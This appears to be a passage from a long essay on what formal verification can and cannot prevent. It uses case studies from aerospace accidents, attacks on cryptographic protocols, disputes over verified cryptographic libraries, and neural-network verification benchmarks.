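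The calculation that failed was used to align the units before launch and no longer had any purpose in flight. On the older Ariane 4, the designers let it run for 50 seconds after the units entered flight mode, so that a countdown interrupted in its last seconds could resume without realigning the units, which took at least 45 minutes. This was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it to avoid changing software that worked.

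Engineers had examined every operation that might cause this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four but left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected to limit the computer's workload. They believed that physical limits or a large margin made an overflow impossible. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

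A proof that the software met this specification would have succeeded, because shutting down was the required response. The Board observed that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it".

A proof that the program had no run-time errors, like those Astrée later produced for Airbus, would have been more useful. It would have had to establish that

|*B*(*t*)| ≤ 32,767 for 0 ≤ *t* ≤ 50

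where *B*(*t*) is the horizontal bias *t* seconds after the start of flight mode. Nobody can settle this from the program alone, because *B* depends on the rocket's path. With figures for Ariane 4, the proof would presumably have succeeded. With figures for Ariane 5, it would have failed and revealed the fault. With no figures at all, the analyser would have raised an alarm, and the engineers might have dismissed it for the same reason that they left the variable unprotected.

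Such a proof would therefore have saved the rocket only if it had prompted someone to look up the trajectory, which it might well have done. The Board found that the source code contained no justification for the decision, and said that the assumption behind it was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately" from outside reviewers. It wanted suppliers of every mission-critical device to declare the limits within which the device works. When an engineer has to state a condition to complete a proof, that condition is such a declaration.

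Engineers would also have found the fault if they had fed an inertial reference unit simulated signals for the Ariane 5 flight while rotating it on a turntable. Instead, they replaced both units with software models in their simulations of the complete flight, and nobody tested the real units on the new trajectory.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the *angle of attack* (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. Boeing added a system called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. A high reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor could activate it.

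The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes both flights. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots trimmed it back up after each push but did not fully counter the last few. On the Ethiopian flight, the readings differed by 59 degrees. A US House of Representatives document (2019) cites the preliminary Ethiopian finding that faulty data from one sensor had triggered MCAS.

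Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, and classified this hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determined how much protection the design needed. In civil aviation no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, but the rules for a major hazard are less strict.

Boeing chose this category because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and respond in time. They could pull back on the control column and trim the nose up, or follow a memorised procedure and switch off the electric trim. This assumption was consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator.

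Boeing had also tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but its testers moved the tail directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. The pilots therefore felt the controls grow heavier and saw the nose drop, but nothing else went wrong. On the real flights the bad sensor also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude.

The assumption had some basis. The same aircraft had developed the same fault on the previous Lion Air flight, and a different crew noticed the repeated movements and landed safely after switching off the trim, but they switched it off only after several activations. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the switches too, then turned them back on shortly before the crash. The NTSB concluded that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed.

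MCAS did what its designers intended when the angle of attack appeared too high, so a proof of its code would have succeeded. A proof about the whole aircraft, like the one for ACAS X, would have had to include the pilots. In a much simplified model, each activation tilts the tail by *a*, and the pilots undo *b* of that before the next one. After *n* activations the tail is out of position by

*n*(*a* − *b*)

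To prove that the aircraft stays controllable, an engineer must assume that the pilots either undo every movement completely or switch the system off while *n* is still small. The proof would make this assumption hard to miss and show how the danger grows if it is false. But experiments are needed to find out whether pilots behave this way when the column is shaking and several alarms are sounding.

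### Collections of accidents

These three well-known cases can't show what is typical. In 1993, Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published a broader study of 387 software errors that engineers had found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of the 197 that could have had serious effects, only three were coding mistakes. Most of the others came from faulty or missing requirements, or from misunderstandings about how the software should interact with the rest of the spacecraft.

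In *Out of Control*, first published in 1995, Britain's Health and Safety Executive examined 34 incidents involving industrial control systems and assigned each a primary cause. It attributed 15 of them (44%) to the specification, seven to changes made after the system entered service, five to design and implementation, five to operation and maintenance, and two to installation.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie looked for every accidental death related to computers up to the end of 1992. In 1994 he published an estimate of about 1,100 deaths, with a very wide margin of error. More than 90% involved the way people and computers interacted. Physical faults in computers accounted for about 4% and software errors for about 3%.

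These results agree with Leveson and Turner's statement that the Therac-25 was unusual, because most computer-related accidents come from errors in requirements and not in code. However, each collection has limits as evidence for that statement. Lutz counted faults that engineers caught before launch, after programmers had already tested individual parts of the code and presumably removed many coding mistakes. The HSE's sample is so small that, even if it were random, the true share of specification errors could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. MacKenzie counted deaths, so one disaster can change his percentages. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers, and those deaths make up most of the 3% he attributed to software. The battery's clock had drifted during 100 hours of continuous use, much longer than its designers expected, so someone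 else might reasonably have called the failure a specification error.

Ariane 5 is just as hard to classify. The Board formally attributed the failure to "specification and design errors in the software" (reproduced in This Day in Aviation's *4 June 1996, 12:34:38 UTC, T + 00:00:39*). Another investigator could have chosen the unprotected conversion, the missing test or the decision to reuse old code. Leveson and Turner consider it a serious mistake to attribute an accident to a single cause, but anyone calculating the percentage of accidents due to each cause has to do so.

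### Faults that never reach the statistics

A fault that someone prevents does not appear in accident data. Suppose that a group of new systems contains 50 coding errors and 50 specification errors, each of which would cause one accident. Careful checking of the code removes 49 of the coding errors and none of the specification errors. Coding errors then cause only one of the 51 accidents that occur. The checking prevented almost half of the potential accidents, but someone who saw only the accident data might conclude that it was a waste of effort.

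The Therac-20 had a race condition that hurt nobody, so it would have stayed out of the record if the Therac-25 accidents had not led people to look for it.

Investigators can also miss coding errors that do cause harm. A fault that depends on a few seconds of typing leaves no broken part. Leveson and Turner point out that anyone can attribute a software error to a momentary hardware failure unless the machine has kept a record of its internal state. Accident statistics compiled in February 1986, after three overdoses, would have listed the one in Hamilton as a faulty switch and the one in Yakima as "cause unknown". They would probably have omitted the first overdose, in Georgia. American hospitals were not required to report such incidents, and a government study found that the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

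The small share of coding errors in accident collections is therefore a poor measure of what proof could prevent. The specification errors in the same collections are stronger evidence, because correct code alone would not have prevented those accidents.

### Leveson and Rushby on where the difficulty lies

Leveson and Turner treat safety as a property of the whole system in which software runs, including people and organisations. They criticise AECL for its programming, but also for failing to follow up reports of injuries and repeatedly telling hospitals that nobody else had had a problem. They recommend that engineers treat software as a single component that may fail, and never let one failure cause an accident. AECL's final repairs followed this principle by adding a circuit that shut off the beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the software did. Ed Miller of the FDA said he could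 not be certain that every dangerous software error had been found, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe. Thirty years later, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that engineers still had too much confidence in software and often let it control the hardware backups.

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International who has spent much of his career on formal verification, also thinks the hardest part comes before the code. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps, including requirements validation, which checks that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, and verification, which shows that the design and code satisfy those requirements. They report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of verification and that all have been attributed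 to failures of requirements validation. They call the 737 MAX crashes a typical but egregious example.

Verification can still be difficult and important. Aviation relies mostly on code reviews, automated analysis and tests, with very little formal proof. Bloomfield and Rushby describe these methods as slow and expensive, but aircraft makers pay for them. By contrast, one person wrote the Therac-25's program, and AECL seems to have done little testing of the software separately from the hardware. An industry that checks its code thoroughly will be left mainly with specification errors, but without that checking it can expect coding errors too.

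The aviation record weakens the case for adding full formal proof of code to aircraft makers' existing practices, although proof might do the same job as those practices for less money.

Supporters of formal methods reply that these methods also find errors in specifications. To write a requirement mathematically, an engineer has to define every term and decide what happens in every case. Engineers on the Maeslant barrier and SHOLIS projects found many faults by writing specifications or proving properties of them. At AECL, just writing down when the strong beam was allowed would have given testers a definite condition to check. For Ariane 5, stating the condition on *B*(*t*) would have made engineers face the question that the project's partners had agreed to leave out.

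This reply is persuasive for omissions, contradictions and unstated conditions, but much weaker when engineers have clearly stated a false assumption. Boeing and the FAA had written down what they expected of pilots, and putting those expectations in mathematical notation would not have made them true. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that modern notations allow some automatic checks of requirements, but say that the process as a whole depends on human skill and experience. After the two crashes, the NTSB called for more robust ways to validate assumptions about how pilots respond to failures, including when several alarms sound at once.

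## Security: proofs of protocols and errors in their implementation

Fallen leaves and faulty sensors violate an engineer's assumptions by accident, but an attacker searches for a false assumption to exploit. Cryptographers therefore try to write down everything an attacker can do, and then prove theorems about every attacker who fits that description. Other researchers have been trying to break the resulting schemes since the late 1970s and publish much of what they find, so we can compare many of these theorems with later attacks.

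### Rabin's scheme

In *public-key* encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published number, but only the person who holds a matching secret can decrypt it. Rabin (1979), in *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization*, built such a scheme on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The owner chooses two large primes, *p* and *q*, keeps them secret and publishes their product, *n*. In the scheme's simplest form, a sender encrypts the message *x* as

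*c* = *x*² mod *n*

which is the remainder after dividing *x*² by *n*. With *p* and *q*, the owner can find the four numbers whose squares leave that remainder. One of them is the message.

Suppose that someone has a program that decrypts messages without knowing the primes. That person can use the program to factor *n*:

1. Choose a number *k* at random and compute *m* = *k*² mod *n*.
2. Give *m* to the program, which returns a number *r* whose square also leaves the remainder *m*.
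3. Compute the greatest common divisor of *k* − *r* and *n*.

The program can't determine which of the four possible numbers was *k*. Half the time it returns *k* or *n* − *k*, and step 3 doesn't give a factor of *n*. Otherwise step 3 gives *p* or *q*. If *n* is 77 and *k* is 10, for example, *m* is 23 and the four numbers are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the program returns 32, the difference is 22, and the greatest common divisor of 22 and 77 is 11.

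Cryptographers call this kind of argument a *reduction*. Rabin showed that it works even with a program that succeeds on only one number in a thousand, though the person would have to run the program about 2,000 times on average. This case mattered to him because a thief could use a computer to search for a payment order whose signature happened to be easy to forge.

*Provable security* means there is a proof that breaking the scheme, within a stated model of the attacker, would solve a problem assumed to be hard. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, for example; people assume it is because they have not found a fast method.

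The model of the attacker soon turned out to be too narrow, because it left out an attacker who can persuade the owner to decrypt chosen messages. MIRI credits the cryptographer Ron Rivest with pointing this out. Such an attacker can follow the steps of Rabin's proof, with the owner doing the program's job in step 2. The attacker picks *k*, sends *k*² mod *n* and reads the reply, and after a couple of attempts has the primes.

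Rabin had considered a similar danger for signatures, since a signer also computes square roots at other people's request. He had the signer add a random suffix to each message and scramble the result before computing the square root, so that an attacker could not control the number being used, but plain encryption lacked this protection.

Cryptographers later adopted a stricter definition of security, in which the attacker may request decryptions of any message except the one under attack. Attackers don't always need full decryptions. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early way of using RSA, another public-key scheme, by sending altered messages and studying the errors that came back.

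### Koblitz and Menezes against "proof"

Neal Koblitz, who helped to invent elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes have spent years criticising provable security. Their *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019) divides a security proof into a description of the protocol, a definition of the attacker, a set of assumptions and the proof itself, and gives examples of failures in all four.

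One example is Bluetooth pairing, in which two devices agree on a secret key. Each device chooses a secret number and sends the other a point (*x*, *y*) on an elliptic curve. It multiplies the point it receives by its own secret number, and both devices arrive at the same key. An attacker might replace the points in transit, so both devices display a six-digit number and the owner checks that the numbers match. In 2009, Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this procedure was secure.

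Lindell's proof treated each point as a single object and assumed that the six digits depended on all of it. In real devices they depended only on *x*. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann described an attacker who replaces *y* with 0 in both directions, and the displays still match. Multiplying such a point by an even number gives a result that many devices store as zero. A quarter of the time both secret numbers are even, and both devices then use zero as their key, which the attacker knows. In Lindell's version of the protocol, the displays would almost certainly have differed.

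Koblitz and Menezes also object to reductions that weaken the security guarantee too much. If factoring *n* takes at least 2⁸⁰ steps, Rabin's theorem guarantees only that a forger who succeeds on one number in a thousand needs about 2⁸⁰/2,000 steps per attempt, or roughly 2⁶⁹. That loss is tolerable, but some proofs lose so much that they guarantee nothing at the key sizes people use.

A security proof can even lead designers to weaken a protocol. Hugo Krawczyk left a validation step out of his version of a key-agreement protocol because his proof did not seem to need it. The step was meant to stop a known attack, and some versions of the new protocol were vulnerable to that attack. MIRI's example of a flawed published proof concerns a 2007 signature scheme that other researchers broke two years later.

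Koblitz and Menezes would prefer to call these proofs "arguments". They fear that a practitioner who hears that a protocol has a proof may see no reason to examine it further.

The website for Koblitz and Menezes's *Another look at "provable security"* lists published replies to their first paper on the subject from Oded Goldreich, Ueli Maurer and Ivan Damgård. In *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*, Damgård argues that people often overlook or misunderstand how far a system can be proved secure and what theoretical results mean in practice. He asks both theoreticians and practitioners to think about these questions more carefully. MIRI cites him in support of the view that reductions are still useful.

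Koblitz and Menezes accept much of this. Like Murray and van Oorschot, they think that a proof narrows what testers need to examine and that even a stalled proof can be useful. The Bluetooth case supports both sides. Practitioners had false assurance for nine years because the proof was about a slightly different protocol from the one they used. If Lindell had modelled the two coordinates separately, his proof would probably have stalled at the point where the attack works.

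### Needham–Schroeder, message by message

Even with unbreakable encryption, people can be deceived about whom they are talking to. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two people on a network, here called Alice and Bob, confirm each other's identity. Its core has three messages, in which *N*<sub>A</sub> and *N*<sub>B</sub> are *nonces*, random numbers that Alice and Bob each make up for one conversation.

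| Message | From | To | Contents | Who can decrypt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Bob | *N*<sub>A</sub>, "Alice" | Bob |
| 2 | Bob | Alice | *N*<sub>A</sub>, *N*<sub>B</sub> | Alice |
| 3 | Alice | Bob | *N*<sub>B</sub> | Bob |

Only Bob can read message 1, so when *N*<sub>A</sub> comes back in message 2, Alice concludes that Bob is replying. She also concludes that the reply is recent, because she has just invented the number. Message 3 gives Bob the same assurance about Alice.

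In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham published a logic for checking such reasoning. Roughly, one rule lets Alice believe that Bob sent a message if it contains a secret she believes only the two of them know and she did not send it herself. Another rule lets her treat the message as current if it contains something new. With these rules they derived that Alice and Bob each come to believe that the two nonces are secrets they share, and that the other believes this too.

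The logic also helped expose weak protocols. The derivation for a related protocol by Needham and Schroeder worked only if Bob assumed that a key he received was new, which he had no way of knowing. Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco had described an attack that exploited this weakness in 1981.

Burrows, Abadi and Needham stated that they did not deal with untrustworthy participants, so their attacker was an outsider. In 1995 Gavin Lowe asked what would happen if Alice started a conversation with Mallory, a dishonest registered user of the network.

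| Step | From | To | Contents | Who can decrypt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Mallory | *N*<sub>A</sub>, "Alice" | Mallory |
| 2 | Mallory, posing as Alice | Bob | *N*<sub>A</sub>, "Alice" | Bob |
| 3 | Bob | Alice, through Mallory | *N*<sub>A</sub>, *N*<sub>B</sub> | Alice |
| 4 | Alice | Mallory | *N*<sub>B</sub> | Mallory |
| 5 | Mallory, posing as Alice | Bob | *N*<sub>B</sub> | Bob |

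Mallory can't read Bob's reply in step 3, but Alice is expecting a reply in exactly that form from Mallory, so she decrypts it and sends *N*<sub>B</sub> back. Bob now believes he is talking to Alice. If Bob is a bank that accepts the two nonces as proof of identity, Mallory can order a transfer from Alice's account.

Lowe repaired the protocol by adding Bob's name to the reply in which Bob sends *N*<sub>A</sub> and *N*<sub>B</sub>. Alice, who thinks she is talking to Mallory, sees Bob's name instead of Mallory's and stops. Lowe then used a program to search every possible sequence of messages in a small version of the system, and proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one.

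The flaw went unnoticed for seventeen years after Needham and Schroeder published the protocol, which is short enough to write on a postcard. An expert proof had not revealed it either. Better code could not have prevented the attack, because everyone except the attacker follows the protocol exactly.

The repair assumes that an attacker cannot alter encrypted messages. With some encryption schemes, an attacker can change part of a message without reading it, and so could turn "Bob" into "Mallory" in step 3. Bogdan Warinschi later showed that Lowe's version is secure if the encryption resists attackers who can request decryptions, a kind of attacker that Rabin's theorem did not cover.

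### The Wi-Fi handshake and TLS 1.3

When a laptop joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, the security standard most networks used for over a decade, the laptop exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford proved that this exchange keeps the key secret and assures each side of the other's identity.

After receiving the third message, the laptop installs the key, sends the fourth message and starts counting its packets from the beginning. The encryption combines the key with the packet number to produce a string of bits, *s*, and adds *s* to the data *m* bit by bit, which gives *c* = *m* ⊕ *s*. If the laptop ever uses the same packet number twice with one key, it uses the same *s* twice. An attacker who adds the two encrypted packets together gets

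*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂

and can work out either packet from knowledge of the other.

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how an attacker could make this happen. The attacker blocks the fourth message, so the access point gets no reply to the third and sends it again. Following the standard, the laptop then installed the key again, which restarted the packet count. The effect was worse on many Android and Linux devices, whose software had already erased the key from memory and so installed an all-zero key instead.

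The 2005 theorem was still true, because the attacker never learned the key from the handshake and never impersonated anyone in it. The proof covered what the two sides agreed on, but its model did not cover when a device installs the key. Programmers who followed the standard carefully left their devices more exposed. Windows and Apple's iOS avoided the main form of the attack because they ignored repeats of the handshake's third message, contrary to the standard.

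The TLS protocol protects web traffic. Kenneth Paterson and Thyla van der Merwe have described the history of its earlier versions as a cycle in which engineers designed and released a protocol, researchers broke it, and vendors patched it. For TLS 1.3, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the standard, encouraged researchers to analyse the drafts before release. It published 28 drafts before the final version appeared in August 2018.

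In 2016 Cas Cremers and colleagues modelled the tenth draft in Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on protocols and can prove that none exist within its model. Their model included a proposed feature that would let users prove their identity partway through a connection. With this feature, a dishonest server could impersonate a visitor when connecting to another server, much as Mallory did with Alice. The working group changed the design by editing the draft, whereas after the Wi-Fi attack manufacturers had to update billions of devices, many of which never received a patch.

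In 2019, after TLS 1.3 had been released, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron showed that it was open to attack when two machines share a preset key and either can start a connection. An attacker can send one machine's messages back to it, so that it connects to itself but identifies the other end as its partner. Earlier proofs had assumed that only one machine would act as the client with each such key. This way of using the protocol is uncommon, and the attack does not apply to ordinary web browsing.

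The timing of the analysis probably explains part of the difference between Wi-Fi and TLS 1.3. The Wi-Fi standard had been final for about a year when He and colleagues published their proof. TLS 1.3 also received far more attention, from many independent groups with better tools, and its designers could learn from twenty years of attacks on its predecessors. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of these causes.

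### What share of failures are coding errors

Most security failures are unlike Lowe's attack. In 1993 Ross Anderson published a survey of fraud against cash machines, then one of the largest uses of cryptography outside government. Hardly any of the thieves had broken the cryptography; most had benefited from programming errors, careless procedures or dishonest staff. One small institution had mistakenly given every customer the same PIN. Anderson relied on court cases and what bank staff told him, so his survey shows what went wrong but not reliably how often.

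In 2014, David Lazar and colleagues classified 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities reported to a public database between January 2011 and May 2014. Only 17% were in cryptographic libraries, the shared code that carries out encryption and signatures. The other 83% were in applications that misused those libraries, for example by not checking a website's certificate.

In 2021, Jenny Blessing and colleagues studied vulnerabilities in eight widely used cryptographic libraries. They found that 37.2% were memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, and only 27.2% were cryptographic. A cryptographic vulnerability can also be a coding mistake, so the share due to flawed designs must be even smaller.

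More recent findings are similar, though they don't come from a representative sample. Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* (2026) reports that the company AISLE used an automated system to find 12 previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, one of the most closely examined cryptographic libraries. Some dated from 1998. The worst was a buffer overflow that might let an attacker run code, and most of the others involved crashes, memory corruption or exhausted resources. Verizon's 2025 report covers more than 12,000 data breaches. Where investigators knew how attackers got in, the most common routes were stolen credentials (22%), exploited vulnerabilities (20%) and phishing (16%).

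These figures don't measure how much harm each kind of fault can do. The flaw that Vanhoef and Piessens discovered has ten entries in the public database, although it affected nearly every Wi-Fi device in the world. An obscure application that fails to check a certificate can have one entry. The figures also omit the attack on the draft of TLS 1.3, because no product ever contained the flaw it exploited.

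### Thirteen vulnerabilities in verified libraries

If most faults are in code, programmers have good reason to prove the code correct, and several teams have done so for cryptographic libraries. In the preprint *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) examined libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries from the company Cryspen (called CE Labs in the preprint), and reported thirteen vulnerabilities that verification did not prevent.

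Nine were in unverified code. In one, two versions of the code for different processors used different byte orders, so some Signal users' messages failed to decrypt. Another was in code that numbers messages so that no two use the same nonce. The code kept the count in 32 bits, so the count silently returned to zero after 2³² messages. The consequences resemble those of the Wi-Fi attack, and RustSec (2026), which publishes security advisories, rated the fault 9.3 out of 10. But a program would trigger it only by encrypting about 4.3 billion messages in one session, which takes 50 days at a thousand messages a second.

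The other four vulnerabilities were in specifications and proofs. ML-KEM, a new standard designed to resist quantum computers, compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 into *d* bits. To recover a number from its compressed form *y*, a program computes

(3,329*y* + 2<sup>*d*−1</sup>) / 2<sup>*d*</sup>

and rounds down. According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, libcrux's specification had 1,664 in place of 2<sup>*d*−1</sup>. Someone had apparently copied the number from the formula for compression, where it is correct. With *d* = 4 and *y* = 0, the specification gives 104 instead of 0.

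The program used the right formula, so this error gave no user a wrong answer. But the error means nobody can have completed a proof that the program matched the specification. The build system was set to accept that part of the proof without checking it, yet the project's documentation listed that part as verified.

The main reply came early in the dispute, in Bhargavan's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (February 2026). Writing for Cryspen, he said that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. He acknowledged two bugs in unverified parts, one of which he had introduced himself, and pointed out that libcrux was still a pre-release library. He also reported that in nine years, the large verified parts of HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use, had remained free of bugs, although its developers had twice found errors in its specifications and users had more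 often found bugs in the unproved code around it.

Symbolic Software published the error in the decompression formula, along with two others, in direct response to Bhargavan's claim. Whether this error refutes his claim depends on what counts as verified code. He can fairly say that the running program was correct. But if nobody has checked a program's proof, its correctness is evidence of good programming rather than successful verification.

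Kobeissi is a party to this dispute. He works at Symbolic Software, which sells security audits. The company complains in its *Cryspen Series* (2026) that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and accused it of bad faith. Kobeissi's paper is a preprint, but some of its findings have independent support, including from RustSec's advisory, and anyone can check the decompression formula with a calculator. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) had already described an unverified fallback in libcrux that produced wrong keys and invalid signatures on some processors. Kobeissi's judgements of how honestly Cryspen described its work warrant more caution.

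He compared Cryspen's libraries with Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found the same types of failure in both, but thought Amazon managed them better. According to Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, a summary of the paper, Amazon checks its proofs automatically whenever the code changes. Amazon also makes narrower claims. It states in its notes, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, that only some algorithms are verified, and only on certain platforms. For instance, *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, by Boston, Breese and colleagues, claims proofs for just two algorithms from Amazon's library.

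Most of the thirteen vulnerabilities lay outside the verification boundary, as in the earlier searches of verified software, but a larger share than in those searches were in specifications and proofs. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) constructs five programs that contain security gaps but pass their tests and trigger no warnings from Cryspen's verification tools.

### Who can fix what

A perfectly verified implementation of the original Needham–Schroeder protocol would be just as vulnerable to Mallory as a careless one. Alice's software company could not fix the flaw alone, because Bob's software would also have to send the extra name. Manufacturers could repair Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices by adding a check, but only after someone had analysed the protocol closely enough to identify the missing check.

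Flaws can also lie in the mathematics of the cryptography itself. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, in 60 hours. It also improved attacks on weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. No product in use was affected. HAWK's designers can still change the scheme or use longer keys, whereas after adoption every user would have to change too.

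Proofs about code address the more common faults. In *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, Chlipala argues that proving almost anything about real code rules out buffer overflows, because an attacker who can overwrite memory can make the program violate nearly any specification. If he is right, proving even a modest theorem about a library would rule out many of the memory errors that Blessing and colleagues counted. He accepts that specifications can still omit timing channels, which the Spectre and Meltdown attacks used to extract secrets from processors.

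Verification can also find faults that testers would miss. Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026) reports that Apple's engineers found a missing step in their code for ML-DSA, a new signature standard. In rare cases the code would have produced incorrect output. The engineers fixed the fault before release. The code is part of a library that runs on more than 2.5 billion devices.

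Such proofs have remained rare because they take so much work. In slides for the 2025 OpenSSL Conference, Bhargavan estimated that each verified component takes PhD students many years, and that covering all of OpenSSL this way would take too much effort. AI systems may reduce that effort. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental library written entirely by language models, with machine-checked proofs for all its cryptographic algorithms.

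In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove that the machine code of Signal's own software provides the secrecy and authentication that its protocol is designed to provide. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, far too many for anyone to read. They depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust and on Lean's proof checker, which had several faults that year. A faithful proof of this kind would have caught the mismatch between Lindell's Bluetooth model and the real devices, because the theorem would have been about the code the devices ran.

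A proof that covered both the protocol and its implementation would still not cover how people use the software. In March 2025 senior American officials used a Signal group chat to discuss plans for air strikes in Yemen. One of them had added a journalist to the group by mistake, so he received every message even though Signal's encryption worked correctly.

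## What has been proved about AI systems

Programmers write a cryptographic library line by line, so a proof can refer to what each line is for. For a neural network, developers instead choose a structure and then *train* the network, which means adjusting its *parameters* (the numbers it multiplies and adds) until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The trained network is still an exact mathematical function, so people can prove theorems about it, but its parts rarely correspond to the clauses of a specification.

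The usual theorem is that for every input in some region, the output stays within certain bounds. For a network that labels photographs, the region might contain every picture that differs only slightly in each pixel from one photograph of a stop sign. A proof would then establish that the network labels all of these pictures "stop sign", while testing could check only some of them.

### One rectified unit

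Most of a network's arithmetic is multiplication and addition. Many networks also contain *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero.

Suppose that a controller receives a reading *x* between 0 and 4 and sets a speed *y*. Its network has one rectified unit, *h*, and all its numbers are invented:

*h* = max(0, *x* − 2)

*y* = *x* − *h*

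We want to prove that the speed never exceeds 3. With *interval bounds*, we follow the range of each quantity through the network. Since *x* − 2 lies between −2 and 2, *h* lies between 0 and 2. We get an upper bound on the speed by combining the largest *x* with the smallest *h*, which gives 4 − 0 = 4. This proves that the speed never exceeds 4, which is weaker than the limit of 3 we wanted to prove.

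The bound is too loose because *h* is zero only when *x* is at most 2, so the two extremes can't occur together. Astrée's false alarm about *x*² − *x* + 1 had the same cause. We can fix it by splitting the problem at the point where the unit switches on:

- If *x* is between 0 and 2, then *h* = 0 and *y* = *x*, which is at most 2.
- If *x* is between 2 and 4, then *h* = *x* − 2 and *y* = *x* − (*x* − 2) = 2.

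The speed therefore never exceeds 2, whatever the reading. One unit gave two cases, but *n* units can give up to 2<sup>*n*</sup>. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, so a practical verifier has to avoid nearly all of the splits.

### Collision avoidance in 2017

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found a way to do this for networks of about that size. Their program extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities, to search for an input that violates the property. It temporarily allows values that violate the rule for a rectified unit, repairs them one unit at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only when necessary. If it establishes that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

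Katz and colleagues tested their verification method on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 rectified units, whereas earlier specialised tools had handled only a single layer of 10 to 20. They proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so when that aircraft is close and on a collision course. They also showed that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

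These theorems are weaker than the one Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues proved about ACAS X. That theorem included the equations of motion and established that the aircraft would not collide. Each network theorem covers only a single piece of advice, so a series of turns that each look sensible might still end in a collision.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them. It reported that the property held in 1,982 cases and found an input that violated it in the other 1,182.

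The best tools still calculate bounds and split cases, as in the example above, but they use much tighter bounds and run on graphics processors. When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu properties, some checks took days and others never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each property.

| Network | Parameters | Property to check |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadcopter | 275 | The aircraft remains stable |
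| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice suits the other aircraft's position |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a slight change to every pixel |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to some or all pixels |

The transformers are the closest in design to language models. The researchers who proposed them as a test gave them only two or three layers and replaced one standard component so that verifiers would have a chance of succeeding. The transformers label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as either transformer and over a thousand times as many as VGG-16. Leading developers rarely publish the sizes of their newer models.

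Developers can train a network specifically to make proofs about it easier, but many of its answers still have no guarantee. One such network in the competition labelled 84% of its test images correctly, but the α,β-CROWN verifier could prove for only 66% of the images that the label would stay correct if every pixel's brightness changed by 2/255 of its full range. For a similar network and a change of 8/255, or about 3%, the figures were 57% and 35%.

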